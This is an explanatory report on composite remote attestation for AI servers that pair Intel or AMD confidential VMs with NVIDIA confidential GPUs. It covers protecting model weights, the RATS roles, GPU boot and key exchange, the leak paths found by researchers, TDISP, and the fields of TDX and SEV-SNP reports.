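# Composite Attestation of CPUs and GPUs from Different Vendors

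## What CPU and GPU attestation each prove

Attestation lets a computer prove to a remote party what it is and what software it has loaded, using a statement signed with a key held in the hardware. Composite attestation extends this to a machine whose components come from different manufacturers and have their own keys. On AI servers, those components are usually a central processor (CPU) from Intel or AMD and one or more graphics processors (GPUs) from NVIDIA, and anyone relying on the attestation needs it to cover both.

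Suppose a company wants to run its model on a rented server. It copies the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to the server in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key. The cloud provider's staff have administrator rights and can open the case, so the company does not want to rely on a contract alone. It sends the key only after the server proves that its CPU and GPUs will prevent the staff from accessing the weights. An auditor checking a developer's claim about a training run has much the same problem, because the developer controls the machines and could falsify what the auditor sees.

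Key release of this kind is a standard use of attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler et al., 2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as RFC 9334, includes it among its reference cases. A manufacturer's service hands over a machine-learning model, or the key to one already on the device, only after the device passes attestation. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs* (Yeluri, Yoon et al.), by engineers from Intel and NVIDIA, describes the equivalent for training on a server. A key broker releases the keys for the model and the training data after both the CPU and the GPU have passed, and the application exits if the keys do not arrive.

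### Terms

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a chip or system that the hardware isolates from the machine's own operator and that can prove its state to outsiders. The usual form on servers is the confidential virtual machine (CVM). The hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, can access the memory of an ordinary virtual machine. With a CVM, the processor encrypts that memory and shields it from the hypervisor and the host's administrators. Intel's technology for this is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an IBM and Ohio State University study of NVIDIA GPU security, explains that each CVM has its own temporary key, which an encryption engine in the memory controller uses to encrypt data on its way to memory and decrypt it on the way back. This protects secrecy and integrity but not availability,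 since the operator can always switch the server off.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of firmware, software or configuration, a short fingerprint that changes if the input does. The hardware records it. Measurements usually form a chain. In a simple example from Birkholz and colleagues, boot code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. Each link depends on the one below, down to a root of trust, which is a key or component that everyone assumes is trustworthy. RFC 9334 uses the term for components that someone has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. The manufacturer vouches for those in a CPU or GPU.

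The trusted computing base (TCB) includes the root of trust and everything else that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A flaw anywhere in it can break that protection. In their survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, Wang and Oswald (2024) note that engineers often treat a small TCB as a sign of a safer design. Wang and Oswald themselves think it unreasonable to rank two designs on size alone. They also write that trusted execution environments (TEEs) are faster and easier to deploy than purely cryptographic ways of computing on secret data, but that the security of TEEs depends on trust in the manufacturer and is hard to prove rigorously.

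A dishonest operator could save a good report and present it again a month later. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, which the chip signs together with the measurements. A matching nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the chip may have recorded the measurements at boot, weeks earlier.

### Who checks what

RFC 9334 is an informational document, not a binding standard, but Intel and others have adopted its vocabulary. The attester is the device that must prove its state. It produces evidence, a signed report that has yet to be verified. The verifier is the service or program that checks the signatures and compares the measurements with reference values, which are measurements that a vendor or owner has declared good. It then issues a signed verdict, called the attestation result. The relying party acts on that verdict. In the opening case, the relying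 party is the company with the key, or the auditor.

The verifier and the relying party each apply their own policy, so they can reach different decisions. A verifier may find that a server is a genuine machine with current firmware, and the company may still refuse to release the key because it wants only one particular server to have it. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point with an office network that should admit only the firm's own laptops, not every healthy laptop of that make.

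Evidence differs between vendors, and checking it requires the vendor's certificates and reference values. The verifier checks the evidence and signs the attestation result, so a relying party needs a trust relationship only with the verifier. It still depends indirectly on Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, because the verifier depends on them.

RFC 9334 describes a machine with several attesters as a composite device, whose trustworthiness depends on an appraisal of all its parts. Its example is a large network router with many slots, each of which boots separately and produces its own evidence. Only the main slot, called the lead attester, can reach the verifier. It collects the evidence from the other slots, adds its own, and sends it all to the verifier. In an AI server, the CVM is the natural lead attester and the GPUs are the other slots.

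RFC 9334's description fits only loosely, though. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft that shares two authors with the RFC, acknowledges that the RFC left two things vague: whether each part signs its own evidence, and whether the lead attester judges the parts itself or only forwards their evidence. Its typical digital example is a CPU with attached GPUs, and its other example is a car whose wheels are separate components. A car with three wheels fails however good each wheel is, and a car with five may pass if the fifth is in the spare holder. So a verifier has to check that each part is sound, that the right number are present, and that each is properly attached. In August 2026 Richardson and colleagues moved the taxonomy to the working group's wiki. A separate draft, *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang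 and colleagues, 2026), covers systems in which several verifiers must coordinate to assess one attester.

### What the CPU report proves

A CPU report proves that the processor is genuine and is running a CVM that started from particular software. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware provides a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, with a chain of signatures leading back to the manufacturer's root of trust. If the company in the opening case built or inspected the CVM's software image, it can compare this measurement with its own to confirm that the operator did not substitute another version.

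A launch measurement identifies only the program that began to run. If an intruder later exploits a vulnerability in that program, the measurement stays the same. The measurement also does not show what the software did over the following month, so the software has to keep a record of the training run that the auditor can trust.

For AI, the larger omission is the GPU, where the model computes. The CPU's protection covers only the processor and the CVM's private memory. This does little harm with most devices, because a CVM encrypts data before sending it to a disk or network card, which never needs to read it. Gu and colleagues point out that a GPU, by contrast, has to compute on the data, so the weights and inputs must sit unencrypted in its own memory. The CVM's launch measurement doesn't show what kind of GPU the host has attached or what mode the GPU is running in.

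### What the GPU report proves

A GPU report fills that gap. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a report from a Hopper GPU shows that NVIDIA made the chip and that it is running in confidential mode, which blocks the host from accessing the GPU's protected memory. The proof relies on a private key that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU during manufacture and that, according to NVIDIA, no software or firmware can read. The report also includes measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, so a verifier can check whether they match versions NVIDIA has released.

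"Known firmware" means less for the GPU than "known software" does for the CVM. The company can build its own CVM image and read the code, but the GPU's firmware is mostly closed and its reference values come from NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the design from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted traffic, and still could not determine some of the internal boot sequence. A matching measurement therefore proves that the GPU runs the firmware NVIDIA shipped, but a relying party mostly has to trust NVIDIA that this firmware is free of flaws.

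The GPU's attestation report does not show who controls the GPU. A driver on the CPU side sends the GPU programs and data and collects the results. If that driver runs in an ordinary virtual machine, or in a CVM whose software the attacker chose, the GPU's protections guard the data from everyone except whoever controls that machine. Wang and Oswald found that most research designs for GPU TEEs therefore rely on a CPU TEE to protect the driver.

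### Why one report is not enough

Suppose the company accepts a CPU report alone. The CVM is genuine and runs the right software version, so the company releases the key. But the operator has attached a GPU with confidential mode switched off. The CVM decrypts the weights and loads them onto this GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, host administrators can freely read a GPU's memory in this ordinary mode.

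If only the GPU is attested, the weights can still leak from the CPU side. The GPU may be genuine and in confidential mode while the virtual machine that drives it is not confidential. The weights pass through that machine's memory before they reach the GPU, and the operator can copy them from it.

A CVM is a complete TEE and is useful without a GPU, but Gu and colleagues write that a GPU in confidential mode "cannot operate independently". The CVM has full privileges to configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes over the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection. Intel (2026) offers GPU-only attestation as an option but warns that it is not a complete confidential computing solution, and recommends composite attestation instead. A customer of NVIDIA's confidential mode therefore has to trust a CPU maker as well.

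### From Hopper to Rubin

Researchers had proposed confidential GPUs well before anyone sold one. Graviton, proposed in 2018, required changes to the GPU's command processor, but NVIDIA's hardware was closed, so Graviton's designers could test the idea only in emulation. NVIDIA later introduced the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode in its Hopper generation, whose main product was the H100. Early access began in July 2023, and NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* page dates the announcement of general access to 25 April 2024.

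Customers then had to check two chips through two separate services. In 2023 Intel and NVIDIA announced a joint alternative, reported in insideHPC's *Intel, NVIDIA to Collaborate on Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Customers could still query each company separately, or they could send one request to Intel's service, code-named Project Amber, which would then contact NVIDIA's. Intel now sells the service as Intel Trust Authority, and its June 2026 documentation covers the H100 and the newer B200, with up to eight GPUs per request. Intel's service evaluates the CPU evidence itself but by default sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service for evaluation. Intel also offers a local verifier as an alternative, but even that relies on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status.

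The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that both generations require an Intel CPU with TDX or an AMD CPU with SEV, preferably SEV-SNP. Blackwell added encryption on the links between GPUs, which Hopper's eight-GPU mode lacks. On a Blackwell Ultra system running a large Qwen model, NVIDIA measured a throughput loss of 1 to 7.5 percent with confidential mode on, so the slowdown alone gives an operator little reason to refuse a customer who demands confidential mode.

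NVIDIA's next platform, Rubin, pairs its GPUs with NVIDIA's own Vera CPU, and NVIDIA advertises it as the first TEE to span a whole rack. Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported in June that it was entering volume production, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs per rack. Some buyers can therefore now get both chips from NVIDIA instead of pairing its GPUs with an Intel or AMD CPU, which gives the question of whether a second vendor is worth having some practical importance.

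### Two questions for the relying party

Even if the company receives a recent, valid report from a CPU and another from a GPU, the two signatures do not prove that the reports came from the same machine. RFC 9334 requires evidence to be securely tied to the environment it describes, so that nobody can pass off a better machine's report as their own. The threat model for confidential GPUs allows the operator to detach a GPU, reattach it, or reassign it from one CVM to another. The company could receive a valid CPU report from one server and a valid GPU report from another while the weights go to an unprotected GPU that sent no report.

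If the CPU and GPU reports belong together, an attacker who wants to fake the whole server has to produce two convincing reports, under keys from two companies, which looks harder than faking one. But the weights are unencrypted inside both chips, so an attacker who only wants to steal them needs to break into just one. The benefit of requiring both reports may therefore differ for an auditor testing a claim and a company guarding its model. It also depends on whether a weakness in one vendor's chip tends to come with a weakness in the other's.

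## Connecting a GPU to a confidential virtual machine

A GPU connects to a server through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard bus for add-in hardware. The operator, or anyone else who controls the host, can read and alter traffic on that bus, so the CVM and the GPU have to agree on secret keys over an untrusted link. NVIDIA's kernel driver, running inside the CVM, negotiates these keys on the CPU side. The GPU's confidential mode depends on the CPU's TEE because the CPU side must also hold a copy of every key, and the host could read that copy in an ordinary virtual machine.

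Gu and colleagues reconstructed this process on a server with AMD processors and eight H100 GPUs, one of which they assigned to a CVM.

### From reset to ready

The setting that turns on confidential mode can be stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and it takes effect at the next reset. An operator can access the GPU's configuration through NVIDIA's tools or the server's management controller, so the guest (the software inside the CVM) has to check the mode itself.

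After the reset, the GPU starts a series of small processors, each of which runs only NVIDIA-signed firmware. The first is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). Its built-in boot code checks its firmware, and on boards with an external Microchip security chip, that chip checks it too.

The CVM gets involved when the FSP starts the GPU System Processor (GSP), which initializes and manages the rest of the GPU. The GSP's firmware usually ships with the driver. The driver puts two images, a small loader and the main program, into unprotected system memory and sends the FSP the loader's address along with hashes, public keys and signatures. The FSP copies the loader and verifies its signature before running it. The loader then sets aside GPU memory, copies the main program into it, and verifies the program before starting it. The host could overwrite either image while it is in unprotected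 memory, but the altered copy would fail verification.

The Secure Processor (SEC2), which NVIDIA designed for confidential mode, comes last. NVIDIA's material is inconsistent about its role. According to a 2023 conference talk, the FSP switches the GPU into confidential mode and produces the attestation report, but according to the company's patents, SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues think this discrepancy doesn't affect security, since both engines are inside the GPU's trusted boundary. The driver code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, so the H100's boot order may not hold for later chips.

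The driver then opens a session with the GSP using SPDM, the standard protocol that a device uses to prove its identity, report measurements and agree on session keys. The handshake gives both ends the same master secret, from which they derive every other key, 44 in total on an H100.

| Engine | Job in confidential mode | Session keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Manages the GPU and answers the driver's SPDM requests | 6: two for driver commands and replies, two for memory transfers, two for fault reports |
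| SEC2 | Checks signed commands, decrypts incoming data, wipes freed memory | 6: one encryption key and one signing key each for user programs, the kernel and memory wiping |
| Copy engines (eight logical engines) | Move bulk data in and out of the GPU, encrypting and decrypting it | 32: for each engine, one key per direction for user programs and one per direction for the kernel |

The GPU also has to block access by the host. In ordinary mode, host administrators can use address windows on the PCIe bus to access the GPU's memory and to read and change its control registers, the small storage cells that configure the chip and report its status. Confidential mode activates a firewall that hides most registers and blocks the host from the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.

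To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that acts as a hostile host and reads the 16-megabyte register window in steps of four bytes, about 4.2 million reads. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent of the fields returned zero, 0.19 percent returned an error code, and 1,042 fields, or 0.02 percent, still returned a value. The 99.78 percent figure slightly overstates the firewall's effect, because 80.25 percent of the fields had already returned errors in ordinary mode. The number of fields that returned a value is a fairer measure, and it fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. Nobody outside NVIDIA can say whether those 1,042 fields matter, because the company doesn't publish its register specifications. Gu and colleagues ask it to explain what the exposed fields do and why the host needs them. Their scan only read registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can still write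 to.

Attestation comes at the end, after the driver has negotiated session keys for an encrypted channel to the GPU. A verifier inside the CVM fetches and checks the GPU's certificates and signed report. If they pass, the guest can set the GPU to its ready state and start sending it work. Because the CVM sets up the channel before it has finished verifying the GPU, the protection depends on guest software withholding data until the check passes, which is another reason the CVM's own launch measurement matters.

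### How a tensor reaches the GPU

After the relying party releases the key, the guest decrypts a tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer of a model's weights) into the CVM's private memory. The GPU can't fetch the tensor from there. Devices normally read and write system memory by direct memory access (DMA), without involving the CPU's cores, but they can't use DMA to access a CVM's private memory.

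So the tensor goes through a staging buffer, which is unprotected shared memory that a CVM and a GPU use to exchange encrypted data. Some documents call it a bounce buffer. The program in the CVM calls CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs, to copy the tensor. CUDA's driver encrypts the tensor with one of the copy engines' host-to-device keys and writes the ciphertext into the staging buffer. The copy engine reads the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that it hasn't been changed, and decrypts it into the compute protected region, where the GPU's processing units work on the unencrypted data. Results return by the reverse path, encrypted with a separate device-to-host key.

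To protect the tensor, the GPU blocks a processing unit from all other memory once that unit has accessed the protected region, so a program can't write its results where the host could read them. Both ends also guard against an operator who records an encrypted transfer and replays it later. They keep a counter for each channel and direction and advance it with every message, so a replayed message doesn't match the current count and fails its check.

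Gu and colleagues inferred part of this route because the CUDA driver is closed-source. They saw the driver fetch the copy engines' keys and make encryption calls, and worked out the rest from what the design would require.

### What the host can still learn

Besides tensors, the bus carries commands from the driver, error reports from the GPU, and signals from both sides that a job has finished. NVIDIA built much of the software that handles this traffic before it had to treat the host as untrusted, and has had to adapt it one channel at a time. Gu and colleagues identified six paths between the CVM and the GPU and examined each for leaks and opportunities for tampering.

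The clearest problem is in the channel the driver uses to send commands to the GSP. The driver encrypts the body of each message but leaves the header in plaintext. Message headers contain a sequence number and the message's length, and the que
headers hold pointers to the next message to read and the next slot to write. A host would first have to find these headers in the CVM's large memory, but the layout makes that easy. The driver keeps a table of the queues' addresses, and the table's first entry is its own address. A program that checks the start of every memory page for a number equal to that page's address will find the table, and can then use its 129 entries to locate the queues and their headers.

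Message length is often enough to guess which command the driver has sent. A host might also be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers, although it can't forge a command. Gu and colleagues treat the exposed headers as a breach of confidentiality and the pointers as a possible partial loss of integrity. They confirmed the plaintext fields in a memory dump but don't report changing the pointers.

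A similar weakness affects unified virtual memory, which gives CPU and GPU programs one shared address space. SEC2 sets up 16 pairs of protected channels for it, but the setup channel's queue pointers and completion signals are neither encrypted nor signed, so a host could redirect SEC2 to a different list of commands. SEC2 should reject forged commands because it checks the signature on each one, and Gu and colleagues again count this as a leak with a partial risk to integrity. Once the channels are running, their queues stay in the GPU's protected memory and the data they exchange with the driver is encrypted.

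Memory wiping has a gap that may be harder to close. When the guest frees GPU memory, the driver sends SEC2 signed commands to overwrite it, and SEC2 signals when it has finished. The commands are not encrypted, so the host can read them. The host can also alter the completion signal, because SEC2 can only decrypt and no key exists for messages from SEC2 to the driver. In principle, a false signal could lead the driver to treat memory as erased before it is, though Gu and colleagues demonstrate no such attack. Older versions of the driver reused another channel's signing key for the commands. Newer versions have two dedicated keys, including an encryption key that nothing uses yet, so NVIDIA may plan to encrypt the commands.

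The other findings are less serious. Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GSP over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of it was spent making the request, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host that watches the channel could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, but the timing would not reveal their contents. On the path that reports memory faults, the host can see only that a fault has occurred. Faults are rare, and Gu and colleagues rate the risk as low.

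The sixth path is CUDA, which carries the weights, the training data and the programs that run on them. Gu and colleagues mark its security as unknown because the software is closed source. Of the six paths, this one matters most to a company guarding a model, and outsiders have the least evidence about its security.

The confirmed leaks let an operator infer something about what the GPU is doing and when, but none exposes weights, prompts or results. An auditor checking a developer's training run has little reason to worry about these leaks, since the developer already knows the workload. The auditor has more reason to worry that the host might drop or repeat commands. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and hiding the timing differences. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper mentions no reply.

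### TDISP: letting the device in

The staging buffer exists because the CPU treats every device as untrusted. AMD's white paper on SEV-TIO (2023) describes an alternative in which the guest decides whether to trust a device with access to its private memory. AMD and other companies in the PCI standards group developed TDISP, the standard for doing this. Intel's implementation is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

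TDISP relies on one security manager on the host and another on the device. The host's manager is a trusted component of the CPU platform that the hypervisor can't control, and the device's is a module that manages the device's security settings. A CVM receives a device interface, which may be only a share of the physical device, since one device can offer several interfaces to different virtual machines.

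Connection begins when the host has its security manager contact the one on the device. The two managers authenticate the device and set up keys over SPDM. Host software has to carry their messages because it controls the mailbox registers used to send them, but it can't read or change the messages without detection. The managers then install keys at both ends of the PCIe link, in the CPU's PCIe controller and the device. From then on, the hardware encrypts and authenticates everything sent over the link, so any switch or probe along the way receives only ciphertext.

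Linux doesn't install the link keys itself, even on processors that would allow it. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (Williams, 2025), a request to add these features to the Linux kernel, explains why. The CVM will later request assurance about the device from the security manager, and that assurance can't rest on keys from the host's Linux system because the CVM doesn't trust the host.

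Next, the host has the device interface locked. In this state, the interface can't perform DMA, and any attempt to change its security settings either fails or puts it into an error state. While the interface is locked, the guest inspects the device by retrieving its certificates and measurements, along with an interface report that shows where the device's registers should appear in memory. The guest can use this report to detect whether the hypervisor has mapped the registers in the wrong order, left gaps or substituted another device's registers. Without the lock, the host could change the settings after the inspection.

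If the device passes the guest's checks, the guest accepts it, and the security manager moves the interface into its running state. The device can then read and write the private memory that the guest has opened to it. Its settings stay locked while it runs. The hypervisor can take the device back at any time, but the device must erase the guest's data before it returns to the unlocked state.

For a GPU, this would remove the extra copy and the software encryption. It would also let the driver keep its command queues in private memory, where the host can't read them, which should close the leaks from plaintext headers. Timing could remain a problem, since encryption doesn't hide how long a transfer takes. In its white paper, AMD describes design goals but doesn't promise that products meet them, so testing is still needed to show how well a given product closes these gaps.

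### What TDX Connect and SEV-TIO add to the trusted computing base

On AMD platforms, the host's security manager is the AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor on the same chip as the CPU cores. Its firmware already manages SEV-SNP guests, and SEV-TIO gives it new commands for handling devices. The firmware also records which guest owns each device interface in a table that the hypervisor can't write to. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates the addresses that devices use, reads this table on each device request and applies the same ownership checks that the CPU applies to the guest's memory accesses. AMD also requires the guest to communicate with the IOMMU without going through the hypervisor.

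Intel gives the job to the TDX module, which already isolates TDX guests from the host. Williams describes the module as "quasi-hypervisor software" running in a protected mode of the main CPU. In *PCI/TSM: PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services*, a set of proposed kernel changes, Xu (2026) explains that TDX Connect needs an extended version of the module because the host must be able to interrupt the long operations involved in setting up a device. In a June discussion on the kernel mailing list, Hansen (2026) opposed cuts to a patch description that compared the extensions to AMD's dedicated coprocessor as a way to move complexity out of the kernel.

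Neither design requires the guest to trust a new CPU-side supplier, since a TDX guest already trusts Intel's module and an SEV-SNP guest already trusts AMD's firmware. Both do depend on additional code and hardware functions working correctly, including link encryption in the PCIe controller and device checks in the IOMMU. AMD's firmware runs on a separate processor, away from the cores that run the host's software, while Intel's module shares those cores and relies on the CPU's protected mode for isolation. It is unclear from the published designs which is safer in practice.

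The larger addition is the GPU itself, which the CVM must trust more under TDISP, even though the link is safer. With a staging buffer, a compromised GPU can read whatever the guest sends it and return false results, but it can't access the CVM's private memory. Under TDISP, an accepted GPU can access that memory. AMD lets the guest limit the damage by choosing which memory the device may access and at what privilege level, but a flaw in NVIDIA's firmware could still put at risk data that the guest never meant to send to the GPU.

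### Support in late 2026

Direct access requires support from the CPU, the GPU and the operating system, and public sources don't show a production system with all three.

Intel has had hardware for TDX Connect for some time. *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*, a post by Intel employee AnandP, said that many Xeon 6 processors support it but expected host operating systems and devices to be ready only later in 2025. According to the post, Microsoft committed to using TDX Connect in future Azure machines, and NVIDIA planned to support it on Blackwell. The Tom's Hardware article *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* still lists TDX Connect among the coming extensions to TDX and says that Intel has given no availability dates. AMD's white paper doesn't say which of its processor generations include SEV-TIO.

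Linux has only part of what it needs to connect a GPU to a CVM. Version 6.19, from February 2026, added PCIe link encryption, with AMD's as the only working implementation. Encryption protects data from someone who taps the bus, but it doesn't let a CVM accept a device. *PCI/TSM: coco/sev-guest: Implement SEV-TIO PCIe TDISP* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) proposed that step for AMD guests the same month, as phase two of four. Phase three opens private memory to the device, and phase four checks the device's certificates and measurements. A kernel that stops at phase two or three would therefore let a guest accept a device without the evidence needed to justify it.

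Intel's side is further behind. Xu's patches from March 2026 cover only link encryption. Xu aimed to get them into Linux 7.1 and called the target "quite aggressive". They missed it, since Tng (2026) was still reviewing the same version on the mailing list in July. An earlier set of patches, *Host side (KVM/VFIO/IOMMUFD) support for TDISP using TSM*, gives some evidence that the remaining steps work in the laboratory. It reports that a device's direct access to a TDX guest's private memory passed an engineering test, but the test used additional code that the developers hadn't published.

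The first test release of Linux 7.4 was out by November, and Larabel (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements*, expected the finished version on 20 December. Phoronix's summary of its virtualization changes, *AMD EPYC Zen 6 PML Support, ARM64 On s390 Merged*, mentions neither TDX Connect nor TDISP. This is weak evidence that support is missing, because a news summary can leave things out and cloud providers can run kernels with their own additions.

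The evidence about the GPU is firmer. Gu and colleagues report, citing the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, that Hopper and Blackwell both support encrypted transfers only through staging buffers. The record contains no later release that changes this. A relying party in December 2026 should therefore assume that a confidential NVIDIA GPU behind an Intel or AMD CPU uses a staging buffer, unless the provider can show otherwise.

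### Why the GPU cannot protect itself from the CVM

With either method, the CVM controls the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the CVM can copy the weights before they reach the GPU. One who breaks in later, after the guest has deleted its own copy, is in nearly as strong a position, because the driver in the CVM holds the master secret from which all 44 traffic keys are derived. With the right keys, the attacker can send the GPU properly signed commands to copy the contents of its protected memory back to the CVM.

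A compromised CVM also makes other attacks possible. Researchers have found ways to spy on NVIDIA GPUs through their caches and to inject code into programs running on them. Gu and colleagues note that such attacks typically require direct access to the same GPU as the victim. Confidential mode normally denies the host this access, but the CVM has it by design.

During startup, the CVM verifies the GPU's identity, firmware and mode, but the sequence that Gu and colleagues reconstruct contains no step in which the GPU verifies the CVM. The GPU exchanges keys with whatever driver contacts it and executes commands that carry the right signatures. If an attacker takes over the CVM, the GPU's firmware and settings don't change, so its next attestation report will still pass.

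## Collecting the evidence from each chip

The software inside a CVM requests a signed report from the CPU and another from each GPU. A signature proves that nobody has changed the fields since the chip signed the report, but not that their values were true. The relying party needs to know who could set each field, because some come from the hardware, some from the guest, and some from the host, which it doesn't trust.

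### What TDX records before the guest runs

The host sets the earliest fields in a TDX report when it creates the CVM. Intel's (2025) specification for the TDX module lists the values that the hypervisor supplies then, including the CVM's attributes, the processor features it may use, and 48-byte identifiers for its owner and configuration. The host can't change these values once the CVM is running, but it can choose them freely at the start, so a company's identifier in the owner field shows only that the host entered it.

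The most important attribute is the debug bit, because in debug mode the host can read the CVM's private memory and processor state. The CPU still signs a report for a CVM in this mode, and the launch measurement matches that of a protected CVM. A verifier that compares the measurements but skips the debug bit would therefore accept a CVM whose memory the operator can read. Intel's quote format has eight bits for debug flags, and Intel treats the CVM as untrusted if any of them is set.

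The launch measurement, which Intel calls MRTD, comes next. The host loads the CVM's initial memory page by page, and the TDX module adds the address of each page to a running SHA-384 hash. The host then asks the module to add the page's contents in 256-byte chunks. The host may leave out the contents of a page that the CVM's own code will overwrite. Leaving out chunks that the reference value includes produces a different hash, so the host can't use this option to hide altered code. Once the host finalizes the measurement, it can't add any more pages this way.

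MRTD usually covers only the guest's firmware, which starts the operating system. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test of TDX and H100 GPUs on Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS, reproduced the expected MRTD with a tool from Google. A match showed that the machine had started Google's firmware, but it did not show everything that firmware does, because part of the source code remained closed.

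### What the guest adds

TDX provides four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, for everything that loads after the firmware. They start at zero, and only the guest can update them. It can't write a value directly. Instead, it submits a hash x, and the TDX module computes

RTMR[i] = SHA384(RTMR[i] || x),

where || means that the module joins the old value and the new one before hashing them. The guest can add entries but can't delete or reorder them, because it would have to find a different sequence that gives the same hash.

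For this to work, each program has to record the next one before starting it. A malicious program can't erase its own entry, but it could record a false hash for the program it starts next. The runtime registers are therefore only as trustworthy as the firmware that MRTD identifies. Each register holds only one final hash, so the guest keeps an event log of the individual entries. The log doesn't need its own signature because a verifier can recompute the hash from the entries and check that it matches the signed value.

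CENSUS tried this with an Ubuntu image that combined the kernel, its startup files and its command line. RTMR1 matched the predicted value exactly. RTMR2 stayed at zero, as CENSUS expected for a machine that boots without a separate bootloader. CENSUS didn't compute RTMR0 in advance and says it is harder to reproduce, because runtime extensions or kernel-level events can change it. An unused register is harmless, but TDX only provides space for a record of the training program, so the company or auditor has to make sure that the guest software writes it.

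When the guest requests the report, it also supplies a 64-byte field called the report data. Intel suggests using it for a nonce, a public key or the hash of a larger block of data. The TDX module copies the bytes without interpreting them, so the report proves only that software in this CVM submitted them. A relying party that trusts that software can therefore encrypt the model's decryption key to a public key in this field, and the host can't read the decryption key.

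The hardware contributes the security version numbers, which rise when Intel fixes a vulnerability. They cover the CPU's components and the TDX module, and the report also includes a hash of the module. Intel can update the module while CVMs are running, so the local report gives both the module's version number when the CVM was created and its current one. A verifier can use the two numbers to recognize a CVM that started under an older, possibly vulnerable module, which might have exposed the CVM's secrets before the update.

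### From the CPU's report to Intel's root

At this stage, only the machine that produced the report can verify it, because the CPU protects it with a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that depends on a secret key no software can read. The guest has to exchange the report for a quote, Intel's name for TDX evidence that a remote party can check.

The guest sends the local report to the host, which passes it to the quoting enclave. The enclave is a small program that runs outside the CVM, protected by SGX, Intel's older TEE for individual applications. It uses the CPU to check the MAC, confirming that the report came from the same machine, and then signs the report's contents. The host can withhold the report, but if it alters the contents, the MAC check fails.

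A verifier can follow the signatures from the quote to Intel:

1. The quoting enclave signs the quote with its attestation key.
2. A second SGX program on the server, the provisioning certification enclave, certifies the attestation key with the provisioning certification key (PCK).
3. Intel's certificate authority for platforms certifies the PCK.
4. Intel's root certificate authority certifies the platform authority.

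Published accounts differ on the quoting enclave's attestation key. Intel's module specification describes a 384-bit key that the enclave typically generates at random when it first starts. According to CENSUS, the enclave derives the key from a secret in the processor. Intel's quote format defines signatures with a 256-bit key and lists the 384-bit type as unsupported. A verifier can avoid the uncertainty about key size by reading the key type from the quote's header.

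The disagreement over the PCK matters more. CENSUS writes that only Intel can access its private half, but in Intel's specification, an enclave on the customer's server signs with it. Intel may well be able to obtain the key too, since Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains that a new server sends its encrypted platform keys to Intel's registration service, which uses them to generate the PCK certificate. CENSUS's warning that Intel could certify an attestation key of its choosing is therefore plausible, even if CENSUS is wrong about who holds the PCK. Anyone who extracted the PCK from a server could do the same.

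Outsiders can check some of this software against its source code. CENSUS rebuilt the quoting enclave, which signs the quote, from Intel's published source code and got the same measurement as the version Intel had signed. It found no way to do this for the TDX module, which collects most of the quote's contents.

Intel is also changing how quotes are produced. On newer processors with a suitable security engine, that engine can certify a quoting program that runs in its own CVM instead of an SGX enclave. In another option, the TDX module produces quotes itself. Intel lists a specification for this option dated February 2026, and *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension* (Xu, 2026) proposed Linux support in June. This method replaces Intel's own format with DICE, an industry standard for certifying each layer of a device's software in turn. The server no longer has to get a certificate from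 Intel first, because the quote includes all the evidence. According to a related patch, *virt: tdx-guest: Increase Quote buffer size to 128KB*, these quotes use a different encoding and exceed 8 kilobytes. A verifier written for today's quotes would need new code to read them.

### The SEV-SNP report

AMD's process has fewer steps because one component both assembles and signs the report. The guest sends its request to the AMD Secure Processor, encrypted with a key that the processor's firmware placed in the guest's memory at launch. The host carries the messages but can't read or forge them. AMD's firmware specification for SEV-SNP defines these main fields:

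- **Launch measurement.** The Secure Processor computes this SHA-384 hash as the host loads the CVM. It covers the initial memory and the starting state of the virtual processors.
- **Report data.** As in TDX, the guest supplies 64 bytes of its choice. A separate 32-byte field holds data that the host supplied at launch.
- **Privilege level.** SEV-SNP divides a CVM into four levels, of which 0 is the most privileged. The guest chooses which level to put in the report, but the firmware rejects any level above that of the key used for the request. An ordinary program therefore can't obtain a report that appears to come from the more privileged software beneath it.
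- **Policy.** The host submits these rules at launch and the firmware enforces them. They determine, for example, whether the host may debug the CVM. A verifier must check the debug bit here too, since it doesn't affect the launch measurement.
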